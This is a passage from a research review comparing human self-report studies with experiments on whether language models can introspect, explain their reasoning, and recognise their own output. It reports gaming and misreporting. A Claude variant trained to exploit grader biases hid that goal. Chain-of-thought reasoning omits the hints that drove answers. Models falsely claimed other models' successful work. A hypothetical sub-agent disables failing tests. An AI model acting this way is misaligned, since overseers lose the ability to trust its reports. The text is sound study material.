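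The researchers conclude that people are usually unaware of how they make decisions but can become aware of it with guidance. Their design allows other explanations. The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped, although Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the transcripts would reveal any hints about the faces. Also, students in the usual procedure saw the wrong face before they described their choice, whereas in the guided interviews they described it first. Spending half an hour recalling a face would probably help anyone notice a different one, and remembering which face you chose is easier than knowing what made you choose it. Even so, the result suggests that it is better to ask people what they did, step by step, before showing them a record that may be wrong.

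### The feeling of having done something

People can also be wrong about whether they caused an event. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley argue that we infer that we willed an act, much as we infer that one billiard ball moved another. We make this inference when a thought comes just before the act and matches it, and there is no other obvious cause. In Wegner's later summary, the experience of will indicates only "that we think we have caused an action".

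To test the effect of timing, Wegner and Wheatley had 51 students each share a computer mouse with a confederate, an assistant posing as another participant. Both rested their fingers on a board attached to the mouse and moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small toys. They stopped the cursor about every 30 seconds and rated how much they had intended the stop, from 0 to 100. The student also heard words through headphones, such as "swan". On four trials, the confederate followed secret instructions to force the cursor to stop on a particular toy. The student heard that toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

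Students felt more responsible for the stop when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds beforehand than when they heard it at either of the other two times. Their ratings at 1 and 5 seconds were similar to the average of 56 for stops that the confederate had left to them. The words do not seem to have made the students steer towards the toys, since on trials where the confederate did not force the stop, they stopped no closer to a toy when they had just heard it named.

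This is modest evidence for such a broad theory. The effect of timing only just reached statistical significance. The confederate often failed to force the right stop, so each timing had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. One objection is that the students felt their own hands move and reasonably believed they had contributed to a joint action. That could explain why they claimed some responsibility, but not why the amount they claimed depended on when they heard the word.

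People also make the opposite mistake and attribute their own actions to someone else. In experiments by Wegner and V. A. Fuller, a confederate's fingers rested on a student's, over keys marked "yes" and "no". The student was supposed to sense the confederate's unconscious muscle movements and answer easy questions on the confederate's behalf, but the confederate never heard the questions. The students got 87% of the answers right but attributed 37% of the influence on those answers to the confederate. A similar mistake occurs in *facilitated communication*, in which a helper supports the hand of a person with a communication disorder at a keyboard. The helper writes the message but sincerely believes that the other person did. Researchers have since tested whether language models can tell their own words from text that someone else has inserted.

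### Clinical cases

Brain damage can produce more obvious false accounts. Some people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, fill gaps in their memory with events that never happened. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may describe going to work the day before. After a stroke, some people deny that one arm is paralysed. When asked to raise it, they may insist that they just did, or say that they would rather not because it is sore. Johansson and colleagues point out that anyone can check such claims and see that they are implausible. The explanations that healthy people give in experiments are harder to recognise as false because they sound reasonable.

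In alien hand syndrome, by contrast, a person may correctly say they did not intend an act. Wegner and Wheatley describe a patient whose left hand groped for nearby objects, pulled at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept, so she slept with the arm tied. She never denied that the hand was hers, but she spoke of it as if it acted by itself. While awake, she could watch the hand and report what it did without inventing an intention. Defendants who say they were sleepwalking also deny intending an act, but they may have no memory of it.

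### When people know more than an observer

In the 1980s the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended some kinds of verbal report. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to, either by thinking aloud as they work or by describing it immediately afterwards. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in their head can say that they worked out 720, then 144, and added them. But if a researcher later asks about something they never attended to, or asks for a general explanation, they have to infer an answer. On this view, many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants failed because they were asked about something they had never noticed was a cause.

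The two pairs of psychologists agree on a good deal, although *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* presents them as typical of a polarised debate about introspection. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and what they plan. They also say their studies do not rule out accurate reports, for instance from people who are told to watch for the causes of a decision and then interrupted while making it. They think people can know an intermediate result such as 720, but deny that knowing it amounts to observing the process that produced it.

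Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), returned to the observer control with better methods. In three studies, they recruited 300 people each to make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. The options differed in nine features, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each feature and whether they had used any of three mental shortcuts. The researchers estimated the actual weights and shortcuts from the pattern of choices. This gave them a measure for each individual, whereas the job-applicant study had only averages.

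The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Around half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature, so they only had to name it to be accurate. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People knew less about their shortcuts. Those who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report using it as those who had not.

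Morris and colleagues then showed observers all the choices a matched participant had made and paid them for accurate guesses about how that person had chosen. Participants described their own decisions more accurately than the observers did, so they passed the test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. The conditions were favourable, because the possible causes were listed on the screen and participants considered them 100 times. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected participants to report accurately under these conditions, but they would generally have expected observers to be just as accurate.

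An advantage over observers shows that participants have some private information, but not what that information is. They may have remembered weighing the features or known their own tastes before they started. They may also have recalled thinking "too much traffic" in words, which Carruthers would count as evidence that they then interpreted, not as direct access to the decision.

The comparison also depends on what information the observer has. In the job-applicant study, observers had only brief descriptions of five factors, while those in the later studies had a complete record of the choices. Beating an observer who has the full record is much better evidence of private knowledge. Confidence and detail in an explanation cannot replace this comparison, because people explained choosing a face they had rejected with as much certainty and detail as they explained their real choices.

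## Experiments on whether models can report their own internal processing

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. The model runs two calculations side by side. One roughly estimates that the sum is in the low nineties, and the other works out that the last digit is exactly 5, which together give 95. But when researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

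Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. The model's answer resembles the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's students gave for naming Tide. The tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so the researchers may have missed something like carrying. Even so, the model's account left out the routine they found.

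*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such errors. A model computes its explanation after it has produced an answer, and nothing guarantees that this later computation uses whatever produced the answer. The model could build a plausible story from the answer alone. To test whether models ever report their processing accurately, researchers need an internal state whose content they already know, for example one they have inserted themselves.

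### Concept injection

This is the idea behind *concept injection*, the main method of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. An experiment has four steps.

1. The researcher builds a vector for a concept such as bread. This means recording the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for the same request about other words.
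2. The researcher tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its activations on some trials.
3. On injection trials, the researcher adds the vector at one *layer*, a stage of the model's computation, while the model reads the question and writes its answer. On control trials, the researcher adds nothing.
4. The question is whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

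The altered activations are h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activations at that layer, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. The prompt is the same with or without the injection, so the model cannot tell from the prompt whether there was one.

Lindsey tested a range of Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, reporting and correctly naming an injected thought on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. The publicly released models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with an actual rate of up to about 3%.

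In the successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before it had mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from repeated mentions of the concept in its own text. Lindsey also checked whether injections simply make a model say yes, and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Opus 4.1 still reported detections on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it did not need to claim a detection in order to mention the injected word.

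The ability is fragile, though. Opus 4.1 failed on about four trials in five even at the best setting. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised an injection. This version is closer to ordinary use, because a working agent isn't told that someone may be tampering with it. The successful reports also contained details that nobody can verify, such as a description of the injected thought as "overly intense". Lindsey suspects that the prompt encourages such embellishments.

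### What the models detect

Only Anthropic can run this experiment on Claude, because it requires access to the activations. Other researchers have used open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on 4% to 54% of trials with a usable answer, and Llama on 4% to 32%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in a total of 80 control trials, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

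The wrong guesses suggest why. Qwen made 4,733 of them, and three quarters were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content of an injection, its wrong guesses should at least have been related to the right answer. Instead, both models defaulted to common, concrete and pleasant words. In another experiment, placing the concept word in the model's earlier turn as a clue raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 18 percentage points but its detection rate by no more than 11.

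Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but have no reliable access to what it is. On their account, a model gives the correct name because the injection itself makes it more likely to produce that word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details.

Some of the detections may reflect a tendency to answer yes. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate at that setting, so this tendency doesn't explain all of the detections. At many other layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked about a different model as when asked about itself. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025)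 also found that injections can push models towards "yes", which makes simple yes-or-no tests misleading.

Singh and colleagues raised a different objection in May 2026, that a model might be able to detect anything odd about its situation, including odd text, without examining its internal states in particular. They therefore added trials in which they did not alter the activations but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

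When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B behaved much as Claude had, while Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported an injection. But Llama and Gemma also reported injected thoughts when only the text was odd. Singh and colleagues then let the models choose between altered text, altered activations and no change, and none of the three could reliably tell altered activations from altered text. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose altered activations. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had changed, and Qwen seldom reported either kind of change.

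This is good evidence that these models do not spontaneously separate the two. It is weaker evidence that they have no access to their activations, because the models were sensitive to the prompt's wording. Gemma detected injections when it had two possible answers but largely stopped when it had three, so part of the failure may be due to the format.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a test that avoids both the bias towards answering "yes" and the possibility that the model is only noticing odd text. The prompt is always the same and contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words, or nowhere, and the model gives the label of the affected word or answers "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model cannot use anything it has already written. Guessing among the ten words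 would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Named the right word after an injection | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These results are averages over six ways of labelling the words, for concepts the researchers selected because each model located them well. Llama's false alarms also varied greatly with the labels. Still, the models could not have got these results from the text. Random vectors of the same size did not produce them, and neither did writing the concept word into the prompt instead of injecting it.

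Zou and colleagues accept that their models may be detecting anomalies, but argue that detecting an internally caused anomaly counts as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's other computations. The two groups disagree more about what counts as introspection than about what the models can do.

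The task may also be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of the open model OLMo 3 32B on one of nine sentences as it read them. The model identified the right sentence 90% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 38% of the time when they made it six layers later. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, identified the right sentence 99% of the time for first-layer changes. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

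An injection therefore has effects that spread through the network with or without training. A model can learn to report those effects without any general ability to inspect its own computation, much as a person can say which finger you pinched but not how they chose their last word. Success at detecting injections is little evidence that a model could report an ordinary, undisturbed computation, as it would have needed to do in the addition example.

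### When a model says no

A model may also have information about an injection and answer "no" anyway. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit behind Gemma-3-27B's answers. They found very many features that each respond weakly to injections. Together, these suppress a much smaller set of "gate" features, which otherwise push the model towards its default answer, "No". When the researchers reset the main gate features during an injection to the values they have without one, detection fell from about 40% to 10%.

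The default answer comes from training. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not one had been injected, so its answers were uninformative. OLMo-3.1-32B could first distinguish trials with an injected thought from trials without one after *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary training on example answers did not produce this ability.

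Training can also make a model too reluctant to report. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse requests. When they removed the activation pattern that drives refusals from Gemma, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Psychologists separate two possible causes of such a change. A person listening for a faint tone may hear it better, or may become more willing to say that they heard it. The standard measure of how well someone distinguishes signal from no signal is

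d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the rate of correct detections, F is the rate of false alarms, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The altered Gemma has a d′ of about 1.8. A model with the same d′ that detected only 10.8% of injections would raise false alarms on about 0.1% of control trials, which would usually show up in an experiment as zero. The figures therefore fit a model that became no better at detecting injections and only more willing to report them.

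The prompt can have a similar effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an earlier turn and stopped injecting them before the model answered. The model reported 0.3% of these injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect.

Smaller models may be unable to report on their internal processing at all. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered parts of the computation in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion) and asked the models what had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, their answers scored 0.5007 at separating real changes from sham trials, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

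Linear probes detected alterations from the activations with 75% accuracy in one model and 96% in another. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations of this type, and it correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials. The information was therefore present in the models, but without special training it did not affect their answers. The original Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, though with less confidence after an alteration. These models are much smaller than Claude Opus 4, and many of the alterations did not represent concepts, so the result does not contradict Lindsey's.

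*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap for an injected "pain" state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. The model learned to name the state without error when trained to do so, but without that training its reports barely differed from those in matched control trials. The largest excess over the controls was 2.2 percentage points.

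A model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. If the company asked its orchestrator whether anything unusual had affected its work on the payments service, a "no" could mean that nothing had, that the model had no access to what happened, or that its training had set a high threshold for reporting it. A probe may be more informative if the company can access the model's activations and knows what to look for.

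### Self-prediction and the outside observer

Many studies of models have no counterpart to Nisbett and Wilson's observers. When Ferrara reviewed the work on injected states, he found only one study with an independent reader of the model's visible output, Song and colleagues' test of sampling temperature. His own experiments also included such a reader, but it was another copy of the same model, and stronger observers might infer more from the text.

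Researchers have used observers more often in studies of *self-prediction*, where a model says what it would do in a given situation. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, then trained a second model, the observer, on records of the first model's behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the first model still predicted itself more accurately than the observer did. This comparison is demanding, like Morris and colleagues' test of people, because the observer had learned from the first model's past behaviour.

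Singh and colleagues point out two limits. Binder's models were trained to predict their own behaviour, so the result does not show that models acquire the ability without such training. A model may also predict its answer by internally starting to produce it. If asked whether its next reply would begin with a vowel, it could run much of the computation that leads to the reply and check the first letter. A different model cannot do the same because it has different weights. The model would therefore have a real advantage over an observer, but it would only be rehearsing its behaviour, which does not require monitoring how that behaviour comes about.

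*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had received no special training. In one task, a model had to name a particular word of its future reply, such as the seventh, without writing the reply first. Ten models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, were right 38% to 60% of the time. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them. But the other models had not learned from examples of the target model's behaviour, so they were easier to outperform than the ones in Binder's study. An observer given a few hundred of the target's past replies might have predicted it just as well as it predicted itself.

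GPT-5.2 did well at predicting its choices in ethical dilemmas. Naphade and colleagues asked it what it would decide after reasoning at length, and its immediate prediction was closer to its eventual decision than its immediate answer to the dilemma was. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But asking about a considered decision may also have led the model to weigh the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fits this second explanation, because the question spread that model's attention over more of the text.

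Other comparisons have found no advantage. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Singh and colleagues re-examined a test in which researchers sort sentences into two groups by the activations they cause in a model, then have the model learn the groups from examples. One way of sorting closely followed whether a sentence described something unethical, which any reader can judge without access to the model's activations. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels so that the meaning no longer helped, the models did little better than they would have by always naming the larger group. For another way of sorting, a simple classifier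 that saw only the input words did about as well as the models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Habits learned in training

Models do better at describing some of the tendencies they acquired in training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to make risk-seeking decisions, and the models could describe this tendency when asked, as Lederman and Mahowald recount. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites related work in which models stated classification rules they had learned only implicitly, and in which further training improved such reports.

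The mechanism may be simple. Bozoukov and colleagues traced the ability to a vector in the model's activations that is specific to the learned tendency. The same vector that makes a model choose the gamble could also make it describe itself as "bold". That description would be true, and would change if the habit changed, even if no part of the model monitored its decisions.

This may be good enough for a developer. If training had taught the sub-agent in the payments repair to disable failing tests, it might say so when asked what it tends to do with them, and the developer could then look for cases where it had done so.

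A model can also learn to conceal a tendency. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated graders used in training by exploiting their known biases. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, although the researchers could find features for it in the model's activations. Asking a model about its habits therefore works best when training has given it no reason to conceal them. Some developers now train models to confess to misconduct.

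### Whether written reasoning names what drove an answer

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer, but this account can be wrong from the start. In Anthropic's tracing work, Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number when the researchers found no sign of a calculation. If the prompt suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it, writing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

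Researchers usually test written reasoning with hints. They give a model a multiple-choice question and plant a hint to one of the answers, for example by having the user suggest it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites another test from that period, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's special training in reasoning, 7% of the time.

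In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 newer open reasoning models the same six types of hint that Chen and colleagues had used. The models acknowledged between 40% and 90% of the hints that changed their answers, and the developer and training method predicted the rate better than the model's size did. Young also found that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall acknowledgment rates up to 13 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

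A user who reads only the final answer learns much less than one who also reads the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In 12% it acknowledged the hint in neither, and in the remaining third the answer mentioned it. Nobody had asked the models to disclose hints in their answers, so these omissions are not lies. Better access to its own activations would not have changed the model's answer in the 55% of cases, because it had already written about the hint in its reasoning.

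In the most recent comparison, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including two closed models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used questions that each model could usually answer correctly and measured how often it followed a simple hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. These are shares of all questions, while the earlier figures are shares of influenced answers, so comparing them can't show whether models have become more or less open about using hints since 2025.

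When Dhoot and colleagues replaced the simple hint with one that the model had to work out, such as an arithmetic puzzle whose solution pointed to an answer, unacknowledged use of the hint fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but nearly always mentioned them. Models tended to mention even puzzles that they could solve without writing anything, so having to write out long calculations, and therefore being unable to hide them, can explain at most part of the result. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made mentioning these hints a habit, in which case other training could remove it.

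If this pattern holds for agents, their written reasoning should be most informative about actions that require a lot of thought. Disabling a failing test requires very little, so the sub-agent's reasoning could leave out why it disabled the test as easily as GPT-5.5's reasoning leaves out a simple hint.

Training changes both how often and how a model discloses that it used a hint. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 3. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often but was also most open about it. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and gave the hinted answer anyway. After preference training, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. Macar and colleagues found that preference training made a closely related model better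 at reporting injected concepts, so training that improves one kind of self-report does not necessarily improve another.

Written reasoning can also mislead when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", so at least one of its two explanations must be wrong. In such cases, and whenever an explanation omits a known influence, readers cannot tell from the text alone what went wrong. According to *What Would Falsify It?*, the influence may never have reached the computation that produced the explanation, or it may have shaped the explanation without being named in it. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by examining the model's internal computation.

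## Experiments on whether models can tell their own past output from inserted text

If a system cannot distinguish its own actions from text that someone else inserted into its turns, it cannot reliably say who acted, even with a complete record of the act. For example, if such a system takes over as orchestrator of the payments repair from another model, it cannot reliably say which of them issued the earlier commands. Confusing sources is also a security problem, because a model that mistakes text in a document for a message from its user may follow instructions hidden in that text.

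According to *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, people can use memories of an event to recognise their own work, whereas a model has to rely on statistical patterns in the text. This is true even within one conversation. A model's network computes a probability for each possible next token, software outside the network picks one, and the network then reads that token as input. If someone else inserts the same token, the network reads the same input and computes the same activations, so nothing in the activations records who chose the token. The model can at best estimate how likely it was to have written the text, so a good enough imitation should be impossible to detect.

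### The label on a message

A conversation contains one explicit sign of authorship, the label that marks each message as the user's, the system's or the model's own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 25 open models register this label. They placed the same short description under each of the three labels and asked the model who had written it. In 13 models, the activations for the message under the model's own label clearly differed from those for the other two. Only seven of those 13 also claimed to have written that message noticeably more often than the others, and none of the remaining 12 models did. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the seven, claimed the message under its own label with a probability of 0.77 and the others with at most 0.07.

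Li and colleagues then edited a few directions in the activations of six models. One edit stopped the models from claiming to have written messages under their own label. The reverse edit made them claim the user's messages more often, though sometimes only slightly. Small changes in formatting also affected these claims. Qwen's chat format normally adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier replies. Removing that block lowered the probability of a claim from 0.79 to 0.10 when the model answered without reasoning.

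The models had not written any of these descriptions, so even the "correct" claims of authorship were false in the ordinary sense. The experiment measures whether a model can read the label. Prefilled text and commands left over from a previous model are also labeled as the model's own output.

### The "bread" experiment

To detect a prefill, a model has to judge whether it would have produced the words attributed to it. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He gave Claude a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and asked which word came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude typically replied that it was an accident.

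Lindsey then repeated the test with concept injection. He added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 now replied that it had meant to say "bread" and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In this case it found its explanation bizarre and took the claim back, but in another example it gave a more plausible explanation and stood by it.

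Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the concept that matched the word made Opus 4.1 disown the word less often. Lindsey compared this with injecting an unrelated concept, to make sure the effect came from the match and not just from the disturbance. Injecting the matching concept after the word, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, but many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

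The model seems to answer the question by consulting something it computed before the word appeared. Lindsey calls this its prior "intention", by which he means an internal prediction of its own next words. If the model had only reread the sentence and worked out what it would have said, the injection should not have changed its answer, because the sentence was the same with and without the injection and Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat it accurately.

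The experiment also shows how to make this check fail. Lindsey had inserted the word "bread", so Claude had not chosen it and the injected concept had not caused it. A match between the earlier state and the later word was enough for Claude to claim the word as its own. Students in Wegner and Wheatley's experiment made a similar mistake when they felt more responsible for a forced stop after hearing the toy's name just before it.

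Nobody injects vectors into a working agent, but an action the agent didn't take could still match what it expected to do. For example, if an orchestrator was about to run the import command and another model ran it first, the orchestrator might report the act as its own. Lindsey did not test such a case. His evidence comes from single words and one form of question, and he warns that the results probably depend on the wording.

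### Inserted opinions

Wang and colleagues measured how often models notice inserted text when nobody has altered their activations. They used 1,527 trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, because a model may reject harmful text without detecting that it was inserted. They kept only the choices on which a model gave the same answer to all seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text favouring the other option and asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own.

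Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. Wang and colleagues summarise such results as *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often the model correctly identifies inserted text and how often it correctly identifies its own. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%.

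These figures are low partly because Opus 4.5 wrote the inserted text itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers asked it to argue for the other side. When other models reworded the text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would notice it rose almost fivefold. The odds rose more than twentyfold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Gemini 3 Flash was no more likely to notice. When Opus 4.5 wrote the insertions after seeing five examples of its normal answers to imitate, it missed nearly all of them.

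| Place of the insertion | Noticed by Opus 4.5 | Noticed when the text imitated its normal answers | Clue it cited most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% | Unusual format (97% of explanations) |
| Opening of the reply | 35% | 0% | Style (77%) |
| A complete earlier turn | 9% | 0% | Style (69%) |

The wording of the question made a large difference, and balanced accuracy fell for every type of insertion when the question did not mention tampering. When Opus 4.5 could reason before it answered, it noticed about 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, but their format made them easier to notice. The researchers could not write into the model's real reasoning, so they put a visible reasoning block in its reply, which Opus 4.5 rarely produces for a casual question. Nearly all of its explanations cited this odd format. For complete earlier turns, which lack this cue, balanced accuracy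 rose only to around 70%.

Models seldom point out inserted text unless asked. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced earlier turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 said that a turn was not theirs.

A model can also disagree with inserted text without noticing that it was inserted. Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual preference without identifying the inserted text as foreign. On ethical questions, it rejected far more of the inserted answers but tended to treat them as its own mistakes. After an inserted answer said it was wrong to wake a niece for school, it gave the opposite answer and called its first response "overthinking". An agent could similarly apologise for a command that another model ran, correctly recognising the command as a mistake but wrongly believing it was its own.

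### Claiming the successes

Wang and colleagues also used longer transcripts, some from agents fixing bugs in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. They showed each model transcripts from itself and from other models, all presented as its own turns, and asked whether it had written them. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80% on the coding runs but only 52% on everyday chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the coding runs and 74% on the chats. A general ability to recognise one's own work should not produce this reversal between the two models.

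Some models relied on how well the work had gone to judge whether it was their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 showed a *success bias*, claiming successful coding runs as their own more readily than failed ones. In one case, Gemini read a transcript of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixing a bug, which ended with a passing test. Gemini claimed the work and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process," though it had no such memory and had only seen the other model's transcript.

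Success can be legitimate evidence of authorship, because if a model solves more problems than its rivals, a solved problem is somewhat more likely to be its own work. But a company reads a report mainly to find out about failures, and a model biased toward claiming successes is more likely to disown them. An orchestrator might take credit for repairing the refund code and blame someone else for disabling the test, even if it did both.

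Opus 4.6 made the opposite error, labeling nearly every coding run as not its own, including most of its own successful ones. Its balanced accuracy on these runs rose from 54% to 86% when the question included an explanation of how insertion works and what signs to look for. With the shorter question, it evidently failed to use evidence that was available to it.

Hidden formatting also affected the answers. The testing software had attached a coded tag to GPT-5.2's messages, which was invisible in the normal transcript viewer but visible to the model being tested. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as proof that a message was not its own, and removing the tags changed its attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. The tag was a valid clue to who wrote a message, but answers based on it don't measure self-knowledge.

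A company may also want to know which agent wrote a piece of code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, gave five models short programs and asked whether they had written them. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% for every model on every set of problems. The models differed mainly in how often they claimed to have written the code. GPT-5 never did so in 1,668 trials, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed between 58% and 97% of programs, depending on the problems and on whose code it was.

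When the models had to pick their own program from a pair, most chose the longer or better documented one. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time against Grok, whose programs were short and mostly undocumented. After Barkhordar and Thapa removed the comments and documentation and replaced the variable names, GPT-5 was right 45% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the code still identified GPT-5's stripped programs in at least 93% of pairs, so the programs still contained evidence of authorship that GPT-5 did not use. Most of the models were small or fast versions, and stronger ones may do better.

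Models find it no easier to identify another author than to recognize their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models could identify which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to chance. For 100-word texts, 94% of their guesses were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts.

### Recognition without a report

A model may treat its own text differently even if it cannot say that the text is its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a difference in *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

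H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible token, and the sum is over all such tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one token, about 0.69 when two are equally likely, and higher when many are plausible.

Five open models each answered the same 20 prompts, and then each read all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, even when all five were told to write as a pirate or a scientist. The difference was close to zero in the smallest models tested and between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion parameters. In OLMo 3 32B, the difference was absent before the training that turns a model into an assistant. It appeared during the first stage of that training, but only for text under the model's own label, and later stages extended it to text under other labels.

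A model's entropy could be lower on its own text because the text is familiar, without any separate judgment of authorship, so "recognition" may be too strong a word. The text consists of tokens the model considered likely, and an unsurprising token tends to make a model more certain about the next one. Asvin G. and Lindsey found the same tendency in a model without assistant training, and when they altered the activations that track surprise, entropy changed too. They leave open how a model works out that it is reading its own text.

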